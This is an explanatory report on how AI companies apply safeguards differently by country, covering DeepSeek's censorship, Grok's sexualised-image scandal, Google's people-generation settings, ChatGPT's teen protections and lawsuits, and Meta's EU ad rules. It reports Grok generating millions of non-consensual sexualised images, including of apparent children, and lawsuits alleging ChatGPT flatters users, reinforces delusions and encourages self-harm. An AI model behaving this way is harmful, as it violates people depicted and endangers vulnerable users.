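DeepSeek could train a second model for users abroad. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, researchers have reduced R1's political refusals by training it further on factual answers, and others have edited the parameters responsible. The altered models kept most of their other abilities. This is strong evidence that a less censored version is technically feasible. Further training also costs far less than building a new model.

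However, it would be difficult to keep such a version out of China, because people there could download the open weights too. The 2023 rules cover public services in China and may not apply to a model offered only to foreigners. But DeepSeek depends on the Chinese authorities for its business at home, so it has little reason to test how they would react.

Foreign companies don't have that problem because they can retrain a DeepSeek model and run it on their own servers. But they have to target the political refusals specifically, since retraining a model for Japanese customers didn't reliably remove its political line. People who use DeepSeek's website get the behavior DeepSeek chose.

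### Whom the default protects

A government can require a default for its own benefit. Some of China's refusal rules, including those on discrimination and terrorism, plainly protect people. The rule against harming the national image protects the state, and it can leave users worse off, because a person who asks what happened in 1989 needs an answer. Withholding Moutai's revenue figures from an investor doesn't protect the investor either.

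A simple count does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. *InfoOps Bench* gives Chinese models credit for declining to spread political claims, but warns that part of this apparent caution is censorship. A regulator who wanted other companies to match a Chinese model's refusal rate would first need to know which questions the model refuses, many of which might be reasonable to ask.

Italy's warning doesn't solve this problem. The AGCM's case was about hallucinations, and its decision doesn't mention political censorship. An Italian who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen gets the same advice to check the answer as one who asks about a recipe. There is no indication that the company may have trained the model to avoid the truth about Tiananmen.

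## Grok and Google's video generator: limits on images of people by country

Douyin's time limit and DeepSeek's Italian warning are meant to protect the person using the product. An image generator can also harm someone who has never used it and who lives in a different country from the user. Elon Musk's social network, X, runs a version of Grok, a chatbot from his AI company, xAI. X faced this problem in January 2026, when it restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people. Some restrictions applied worldwide and others only where the pictures were illegal. Google had published regional rules for its image and video generators in its developer documentation before the Grok scandal.

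### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, X added a feature for altering real photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so outsiders could count them.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

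The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The two estimates are compatible because the Center's covers a longer period and includes men and children.

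The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. That is 0.5% of the total and is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the analysis could also have misjudged people's ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum. The Center counted sexualised images that probably depict children, a category that may not match the legal definition of abuse material.

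Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore have been harmless, though the outcry from victims shows that many were not.

### What X restricted, and where

On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. TechSpot reported that the limit covered only public requests to Grok's account, and that free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and in the separate Grok app. A paywall also doesn't limit what subscribers can request.

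Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. In the United States, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, citing an analysis of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year. More than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*.

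X announced its main restrictions a few hours later. It said Grok's account no longer allowed "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user, including subscribers. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. As an "extra layer of protection", only subscribers could now create or edit any images through Grok's account (Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026)).

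Editing starts from an existing photo, such as one a woman has posted of herself, while generating can start from a written request that names a celebrity. X therefore announced a worldwide block on editing and a regional one on generating. Some reports confused the two blocks. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that the limit on editing applied only where the resulting images were illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* correctly describes it as applying in every jurisdiction.

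If X could block edits for everyone, it could presumably have blocked the generation of similar images for everyone too. Limiting the generation block to certain countries therefore looks like a policy choice rather than a technical constraint.

X changed the product 16 days after launching the feature, much faster than the DSA has changed anything in TikTok's main app. But X faced national bans, investigations and the threat of removal from app stores at the same time, and the dates don't show which mattered most.

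### Did the limits hold?

Early tests found gaps in Grok's limits. On the afternoon of 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change images with Grok, and staff at The Verge also found that editing was available. A week later, Engadget wrote that the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos. X's wording may explain this, since it mentioned only Grok's account and Grok within X.

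X may not have finished introducing the changes when the tests were run on 15 January. That excuse is much weaker for the dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes that *Wired* found on Grok.com in June, which showed celebrities and an American elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users could have made some of these images before January, in which case xAI had failed to remove them rather than to prevent them. But guides to evading the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

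None of these tests gives a rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample ended on 9 January, five days before the main restrictions, so it can't be used to measure their effect. A second sample, drawn the same way in late January, would have shown whether the share of sexualised images had fallen. Comparing requests from countries with and without the geoblock could have separated its effect from that of the worldwide limit on editing.

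Clubic also reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. That figure covers Grok's legal risks in general, so it doesn't show how much a worldwide block would save. If stricter limits everywhere would avoid much of that liability, they might cost the company less than the regional limits.

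### Why a geoblock doesn't protect the person in the picture

Grok's geoblock depends on the user's location, not the location of the person pictured. The geoblock in Britain stops people there from generating a picture of a British politician in her underwear, but a man in a country with no relevant law can still generate one and post it on X, where her constituents may see it.

This would happen even if X located every user correctly. Douyin's time limit is meant to protect the user, so the user's location is roughly the right thing to check. When an image shows somebody else, the company would need to know where the person depicted lives, and it usually can't tell that from a name or a face. A rule that protects that person regardless of who makes the request has to apply to every user or depend on the consent of the person depicted. X's worldwide limit on editing photos is the right kind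 of rule, if it works.

X could also hide the picture from viewers in Britain. Ofcom says its job is to judge whether sites have taken appropriate steps to protect people in the UK from illegal content (*Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, nen.press), and hiding a picture there might count as such a step. That may be enough when content harms the people who view it. But this picture harms the politician when people abroad see it, and they may include her relatives or colleagues.

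Viewers can also copy the picture to other sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait.

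The DSA's strictest duties don't apply to the small sites, many of them offshore, where most of the harm occurs. Shultz and colleagues contrast EU law, which sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, with new American and British rules that require removal within 48 hours. A removal deadline at least applies no matter where the image was made, but an offshore site may ignore it.

### The British and European investigations

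Ofcom's case narrowed on 3 February, when it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because the Online Safety Act limits its power to investigate images created by standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*, 2026). It could still examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the social network. This leaves out the standalone Grok app, where some of the gaps in January's restrictions reportedly remained.

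In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok using accounts and devices under its own control. These tests could provide better evidence than journalists' spot checks. On 14 October, Ofcom limited its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting (Digital Policy Alert). The case is still open. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*).

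The European Commission opened its own case under the DSA on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission will assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. In early December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as pending.

X's risk assessments are probably its weakest point. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X appears to have left Grok out altogether, whereas in the TikTok case the Commission has to argue about how well the company assessed its feed.

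Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, though the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. This suggests that X and xAI may have lacked adequate safeguards to apply in any country, in addition to the problem of where they applied the ones they had.

### The EU ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from this summer, added both bans.

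The ban applies to a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, if the system is intended to make such material, as a dedicated undressing app is. It also applies if a general system like Grok can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the provisions in full. Businesses and others who use a system break the rule only if they use it to make the banned material.

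The regulation doesn't require a provider to prevent every image. It lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A company that announced restrictions but ignored reports that they were failing would have trouble meeting this standard.

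However, the EU ban is narrower than X's January restrictions. It covers depictions of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, and of sexually explicit activity, but not realistic, partly nude images that show neither. It therefore usually won't cover a picture of a real woman in an ordinary bikini, which X's geoblock is meant to stop where such pictures are illegal. Many of the 3 million images in the Center's estimate may also fall outside the ban.

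| Image of a real person without consent | Grok on X, under the January rules | Added by the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Photo edited to put the person in a bikini | Blocked worldwide | Usually nothing |
| Bikini image generated from a description | Blocked only where illegal | Usually nothing |
| Realistic nudity or sexual activity | X removes posts showing non-consensual nudity | The provider must have adequate safeguards against making it |

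The table gives the law and the rules X announced, but Grok may not always follow them, given *Wired*'s findings. Whether Grok will generate a bikini image for someone in Belgium, for example, depends on how X interprets Belgian law.

For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), but Grok is an exception. The regulation gives the Commission power over AI built into the largest platforms, and over AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. That probably covers both Grok on X and the standalone app, so the EU shouldn't have the gap that hampers Ofcom.

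For AI inside a large platform, the Commission is supposed to start with the platform's DSA risk assessment, but X's past assessments would have given it nothing to use. The Commission's consultation on guidelines for the ban runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Enforcement against smaller undressing apps depends more on national governments, and 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper enforcement framework (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

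The ban could still leave the location problem partly unsolved. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company might add safeguards only for users in the EU, and a user in Texas could then still digitally undress a woman in Lyon. The Act also covers foreign providers when a system's output is used in the EU, which might include such a picture if it circulated in France. Regulators have not yet tested that argument under this ban, but it would give companies a reason to apply the safeguards everywhere.

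### Google's setting for generating people

Other companies can build Google's video generator, Veo, and its image generator, Imagen, into their own products. According to Google's developer documentation in 2025, a setting called "personGeneration" controlled whether the generated images and videos could show people. It had three values: "dont_allow" blocked people, "allow_adult" permitted adults but not children, and "allow_all" permitted both. Google offered fewer of these options in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, and the Middle East and North Africa.

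| Model and type of request | In those regions | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | No people, or adults only (default) | No people, adults only (default), or everyone |
| Veo 2, video from text | No people (default), or adults only | No people, adults only, or everyone |
| Veo 3, video from text | Adults only | Everyone |
| Veo 3, video from a starting image | Adults only | Adults only |

Google revises these pages as it releases new models, so the current values may differ. The documentation gave no reason for the regional limits it listed. The regions have very different laws on privacy, children and sexual images, so general legal caution seems a more plausible explanation than any single law.

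Developers generating video from text with Veo 3 could not choose the stricter setting outside the regions where Google imposed it. A developer in Canada could not use it to keep children out of a product's videos, although Google already applied it to developers in France. It's hard to see a technical reason for this difference.

Google's rules are easier to check than X's because they name the regions and the permitted values. If a tester in Paris gets a video with a child in it from Veo 3, the safeguard has failed. If a tester in Brussels gets a bikini image from Grok, the filter may have failed, or X may have decided that Belgian law allows the image. Developers can also plan around a published value, whereas X's rule can change whenever its lawyers reinterpret a country's law.

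Publishing a rule in advance doesn't make it a better safeguard, though. Google's setting distinguishes adults from children but doesn't account for consent, so under "allow_adult" other filters would have to stop somebody from making a humiliating video of a colleague. And as with Grok's geoblock, the German limit doesn't protect a child in Germany from a user in Brazil.

Google partly avoided this problem with Veo 3 by applying the adults-only rule in every region when a user supplied a starting image. Those videos are the most likely to show a particular real child.

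## ChatGPT: an Italian order, late European releases and protections for teenagers

X and Google chose their own regional limits on images of people, but Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there in 2023 and set conditions for its return. Since then, European rules have mainly delayed new ChatGPT features in Europe. OpenAI's biggest change for young users, a version for teenagers launched in August 2026, applies worldwide and followed lawsuits in the United States.

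### Italy's 2023 order

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Garante also objected to the lack of age checks and questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy.

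The Garante's *ChatGPT* statement of 12 April 2023 set the conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and show it to Italians before they registered. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and correct or erase false information about themselves. Finally, it had to require Italians to declare their age.

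The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 September to build an age verification system that would keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists most of the changes, and ANSA (2023) quotes the Garante on how widely the new information was shared.

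| Change in April 2023 | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| "Welcome back" page with the new notices, and an age declaration | Italy |
| Form for keeping chats out of training data | Europe |
| More information about the use of personal data | Europe, and in some cases elsewhere |
| Switch for turning off chat history and training on new chats | Worldwide |

OpenAI announced the history switch on 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. The Garante had demanded a right to object, so the order may well have hastened the switch's release. But OpenAI announced a business subscription with stricter data controls at the same time, which suggests that paying customers wanted something similar.

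OpenAI also gave up little by offering the switch everywhere, because it is optional. The company still trains on the chats of consumers who leave the setting alone, as most probably do. Italy therefore helped to spread an opt-out from training, but didn't change the default.

### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News reported, and had not given users enough information. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

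A court in Rome annulled both penalties on 18 March 2026. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it is based. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. But in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case over to the Irish regulator.

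OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, but the judge examined only this one, so the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one GDPR fine in this field and "zero survivors".

The annulment had little effect on the product, since OpenAI had made its changes a year and a half before the fine to get back into Italy, and the threat of staying offline there was evidently enough to prompt them. But the ruling makes it harder for one country to repeat what Italy did in 2023, at least against a company with an office in Dublin. It does not protect DeepSeek in the same way, because DeepSeek has no offices outside China.

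### Features that reach Europe late

Italians lost a product they already had. It is more common for OpenAI to launch a feature elsewhere and make Europeans wait.

OpenAI said external reviews in some jurisdictions delayed Advanced Voice, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, and an upgrade that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* blames EU regulation for the late arrival of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026, it held the system back in the EU for some weeks "to account for regional requirements", according to Panzer (2026) in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.

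| Feature | First broad release | EU release | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days | External review |
| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | EU regulation (Techzine) |
| Memory of past chats | 10 April 2025 | Early May 2025 | About 28 days | External review |
| Age prediction | 20 January 2026 | Planned for "the coming weeks" | Some weeks | Regional requirements |
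| Record & Replay | 18 June 2026 | Not at launch | Open at launch | None |

Record & Replay lets a user demonstrate a task on a Mac so that OpenAI's software can repeat it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes exclude the EU, Britain and Switzerland from the launch without giving a reason. European users also waited longer for Dots, an assistant that acts on its own initiative. It reached European Pro subscribers on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI was already extending it to the cheaper Plus plan elsewhere, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*.

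The rule behind a delay is often hard to identify. Euronews (2024) suggested that the GDPR might have held up Advanced Voice in the EU. But Britain, whose privacy law is still close to the GDPR, got the feature earlier. CEPA, a policy institute, points instead to the EU's AI Act, which bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and might affect a model that can detect a speaker's mood. OpenAI, however, released the feature in the EU before that ban took effect in February 2025. Experts also told Euronews that companies might be using delays to pressure European policymakers.

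*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, and regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases (Euronews, 2026). Most models therefore reached Europe on time. The features in the table above listen to users, remember them or watch their screens, so they probably raise more privacy questions than a new model does.

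When Sora was released in Europe, it seems to have been the same product as elsewhere, according to Techzine, and so no safer. The European version of the memory upgrade was somewhat safer. When OpenAI extended the upgrade to free accounts in June 2025, Europeans had to turn it on themselves, while people elsewhere who already used memory got it automatically. OpenAI could easily have used this more protective default everywhere.

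A delay can also have some value even if the product does not change, because faults may be found elsewhere first. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, defended waiting up to half a year to be sure about a technology. But unless somebody uses the time to test or fix the feature, Europeans get the same risks a few weeks later.

### GPT-5.6: a delay that no law required

In June 2026, the US government delayed GPT-5.6 without using a statute. Because of security concerns, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

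OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared it after further tests and that OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

An executive order that month had asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for early government access, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company complained that such a process should not "become the long-term default". But OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might lead to an order. About two weeks earlier, the administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models, and Anthropic took them offline despite disputing the order (Fortune, 2026).

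The request also had a wider reach than any European rule in the table. Developers in Berlin and Nairobi had to wait for GPT-5.6 along with Americans, although their governments had made no such request.

### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

TikTok relies mainly on the age a user gives at sign-up, while Douyin's lockout depends on real-name registration. OpenAI's approach falls between these, with an age prediction system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. A 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may therefore still get the teenage version.

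According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult mistakenly placed under the protections for teenagers can have them removed by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. It tells OpenAI the user's age or date of birth and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account.

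This spares most adults an identity check, but the errors could affect many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million of 100 million accounts belong to minors. If the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors, it puts 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults in the teenage version. A third of the people in that version would be adults, and a million minors would still have the adult version. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes, but gives no error rate in its help pages.

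OpenAI may also gain from the system. PC Gamer expected age checks to prepare the way for more adult-themed features, which would be much riskier to offer if the company couldn't tell which users were children.

### What changes by default

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version the company launched on 18 August. This version applies automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 and to those the system classifies as under 18. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* that OpenAI expected the global rollout to take about two weeks, with Australia following on 8 September.

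The teenage version handles self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content more cautiously. OpenAI's specification also bars the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Teenagers see no adverts, get reminders to take breaks, and may get a warning before they upload a sensitive image. If a user seems to want ChatGPT to do their homework, it can suggest a study mode that works through the problem in steps.

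ChatGPT has no daily time limit. Parents who link their account to their child's can set "quiet hours" that restrict access at certain times, but without them a teenager can use ChatGPT all night. Parents can't read the conversations, although OpenAI may alert them in some high-risk situations.

OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models answer difficult questions from under-18s. These tests can show whether a model follows the rules, but not whether teenagers using this version are less lonely or less likely to hurt themselves. TikTok provides even less evidence about its time prompt.

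### Italy still has a stricter age check

The teenage version of ChatGPT is much the same everywhere, but the age check varies by country. In most countries, people who ignore the request to verify their age keep their accounts with the teenage protections on, while in Italy they can lose their accounts.

| | Usual rule | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Does an adult have to verify? | Only to leave the teenage version | Yes, within 60 days of the request |
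| What Persona may ask for | Selfie, document or both, by country | Possibly both |
| What happens if the user does nothing | Teenage protections stay on | OpenAI deactivates the account |
| Who verifies a user aged 13 to 17? | Nobody needs to | A parent or guardian, to recover a deactivated account |

In *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, OpenAI writes that some locations require verification by law, but it describes only Italy's requirements in detail. An email quoted on its user forum, in *Account disabled*, also refers to "legal requirements in Italy". These requirements most likely come from the 2023 order, which demanded almost exactly this system. The Rome court annulled the later fine but did not change the order.

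An Italian user who misses the deadline may have to verify twice. A check through the payments company Stripe reopens the account but doesn't change the user's age status, so an adult in the teenage version then has to verify through Persona as well.

Italy therefore shows that OpenAI can require an age check from every user in a large country. The main commercial risk of doing the same elsewhere is that users will give up on ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many Italians did.

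### American lawsuits and state laws

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the suit treated ChatGPT as a defective product and named chief executive Sam Altman personally. The complaint alleged that the free version had no age verification. Age prediction had been running since January, but predicting a user's age isn't the same as verifying it, so the allegation could be literally true but omit an important safeguard. Other states were investigating by then, and OpenAI cited age prediction and its parental controls in its defence.

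Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and of simulating compassion to win users' trust. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The claims rest on state consumer protection laws, as do most of the states' cases against TikTok.

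OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The teenage version was then less than two months old. It is no defense against claims about harm before its release, or against the states' claim that OpenAI also misled adults.

State laws may also have shaped the new defaults. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. ChatGPT for Teens gives both reminders. The law may not cover general assistants, but including the reminders costs less than litigating whether it does.

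OpenAI could have limited the version to the United States, as it limits compulsory verification to Italy. One reason not to is that it also faces legal risk elsewhere, since British Columbia sued in September. The possible damages are also large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Compared with that sum, losing some use by teenagers in other countries may have seemed too small a loss to justify a second version. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had announced the age prediction system in September 2025, before any state sued.

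OpenAI couldn't meet some of the states' demands only in those states. It could change ChatGPT's warnings for Iowans alone, but some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI couldn't comply with that restriction in Iowa while developing such a model for users elsewhere.

European law applies less fully to ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this designation covers how ChatGPT retrieves information, not how it converses. The duty to protect minors, which the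 Commission used against TikTok's account settings, applies only to platforms.

### What OpenAI says it won't change for a country

Governments also ask OpenAI for versions that suit local languages, laws and values. The company is testing one for students in Estonia, and eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working on another for the United Arab Emirates with the Abu Dhabi company G42.

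OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on localised versions of ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI won't allow any version to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or excluding people from civic life. Users should also have easy access to information critical to their safety.

The policy lets ChatGPT omit information if a country's law requires it, but each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. DeepSeek's users get no such explanation when the model declines to discuss Tiananmen. With one, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

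However, OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them. Allowing legal omissions is also in some tension with promising not to change the balance of facts, because omissions can make an answer one-sided. The Emirati version would be a good test of the rules. If testers ask ChatGPT the same political questions in Abu Dhabi and in Paris, the Abu Dhabi answers should label every omission made for legal reasons.

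## Meta in the European Union: withheld AI and less personalised advertising

Companies rarely disclose what a regional safeguard costs them, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, comes closer than most to doing so. It reports its European advertising revenue every quarter, and it warned investors that EU rules on personalised adverts would reduce that revenue. Meta has also delayed or withheld AI products in the EU, as OpenAI has with some features, and Meta blamed regulation. The revenue figures help readers judge how seriously to take that explanation.

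### From consent to a paid subscription

Meta's advertising system predicts which adverts a person will respond to, using their activity on Meta's apps and data from other companies' websites and apps. The GDPR requires a legal basis for this, such as the person's consent. Meta used to rely on a different basis, arguing that personalised adverts were part of its contract with users.

In 2021 Ireland's data protection regulator largely accepted that argument and proposed a modest fine. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, overruled it. The fine that followed in January 2023 was €390 million, more than ten times what Ireland had first proposed, according to The Information.

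Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in personalising adverts, which would also have made consent unnecessary. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in July 2023. It added that a company could offer an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee, to people who refused consent. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to consent to personalised adverts or to pay for a version without adverts. The subscription at first cost €9.99 a month on the web. It now costs €5.99 there, or €7.99 in the phone apps, plus a further fee for each extra account.

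The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, also created a problem for this model. It requires them to get consent before combining a person's data from different services. In the European Commission's view, people who refuse should get an "equivalent" version with less personalised adverts (Peers, in *Meta Falls Afoul of Europe's Regulators*). A paid subscription did not meet that requirement.

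In November 2024 Meta added a free option with "less personalised ads". It chose these ads mainly based on what the person was looking at in that session, plus a few details such as age, gender and location. Users could not skip some ads for several seconds.

The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between consenting to personalised ads and paying. Meta has appealed. According to Wani, in *Meta to Give EU Users a Choice on Personalised Ads*, the Commission warned in June that daily fines might follow. In December Meta committed to offering users a new choice from January 2026.

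The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice, but the free option was already a year old by then. Meta (2026) says in its annual compliance report that the Commission "compelled" it to change how it presented the option.

### No default, and no published uptake

The new screens first ask adults whether they want to subscribe or use the service free with adverts. Those who choose adverts and agree to the use of their data must then choose between personalised and less personalised adverts. Users could close the screens at first, but Meta said in its report that this would end in March 2026. It also planned two reminders in 2026 that users could dismiss, and one in January 2027 that they couldn't.

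Anyone who wants to keep using Facebook for free therefore has to choose between the two kinds of advert, and neither is the default. This is a stronger intervention than TikTok's European feed without profiling, which users have to find and switch on, but weaker than making less personalised adverts the default.

Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many people choose each option. The Commission said it would ask Meta and others for evidence on uptake and impact once the new choice was in place.

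The option also covers less than its name might suggest, because Meta still profiles these users to personalise the posts and videos they see. No one seems to have measured whether people who choose the option are better off.

### What Meta told investors, and what happened

A week after the 2025 fine, Meta said it expected to have to change its advertising model. It said the changes could cause "a materially worse user experience for European users and a significant impact" on its European business, possibly as early as the third quarter of that year (MyJoyOnline). In its July results, Meta (2025) repeated that further changes could have a "significant negative impact" on European revenue "as early as later this quarter".

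Meta's tone was calmer by January 2026, when it told investors it had "aligned with the European Commission" on the changes (Meta, 2026). On a call with analysts that July, Meta said it was "seeing the impact" of the option "now that it's fully rolled out", as quoted in *Meta 2Q'26* (2026) by the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives.

The table uses the regional figures Meta (2026) published with its second-quarter results. Growth is relative to the same quarter a year earlier.

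| Quarter | European advertising revenue | Growth in Europe | Growth in the US and Canada | Growth in Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $11.4 billion | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| Q3 2025 | $12.1 billion | 29% | 23% | 24% |
| Q4 2025 | $14.2 billion | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | $13.3 billion | 40% | 30% | 29% |
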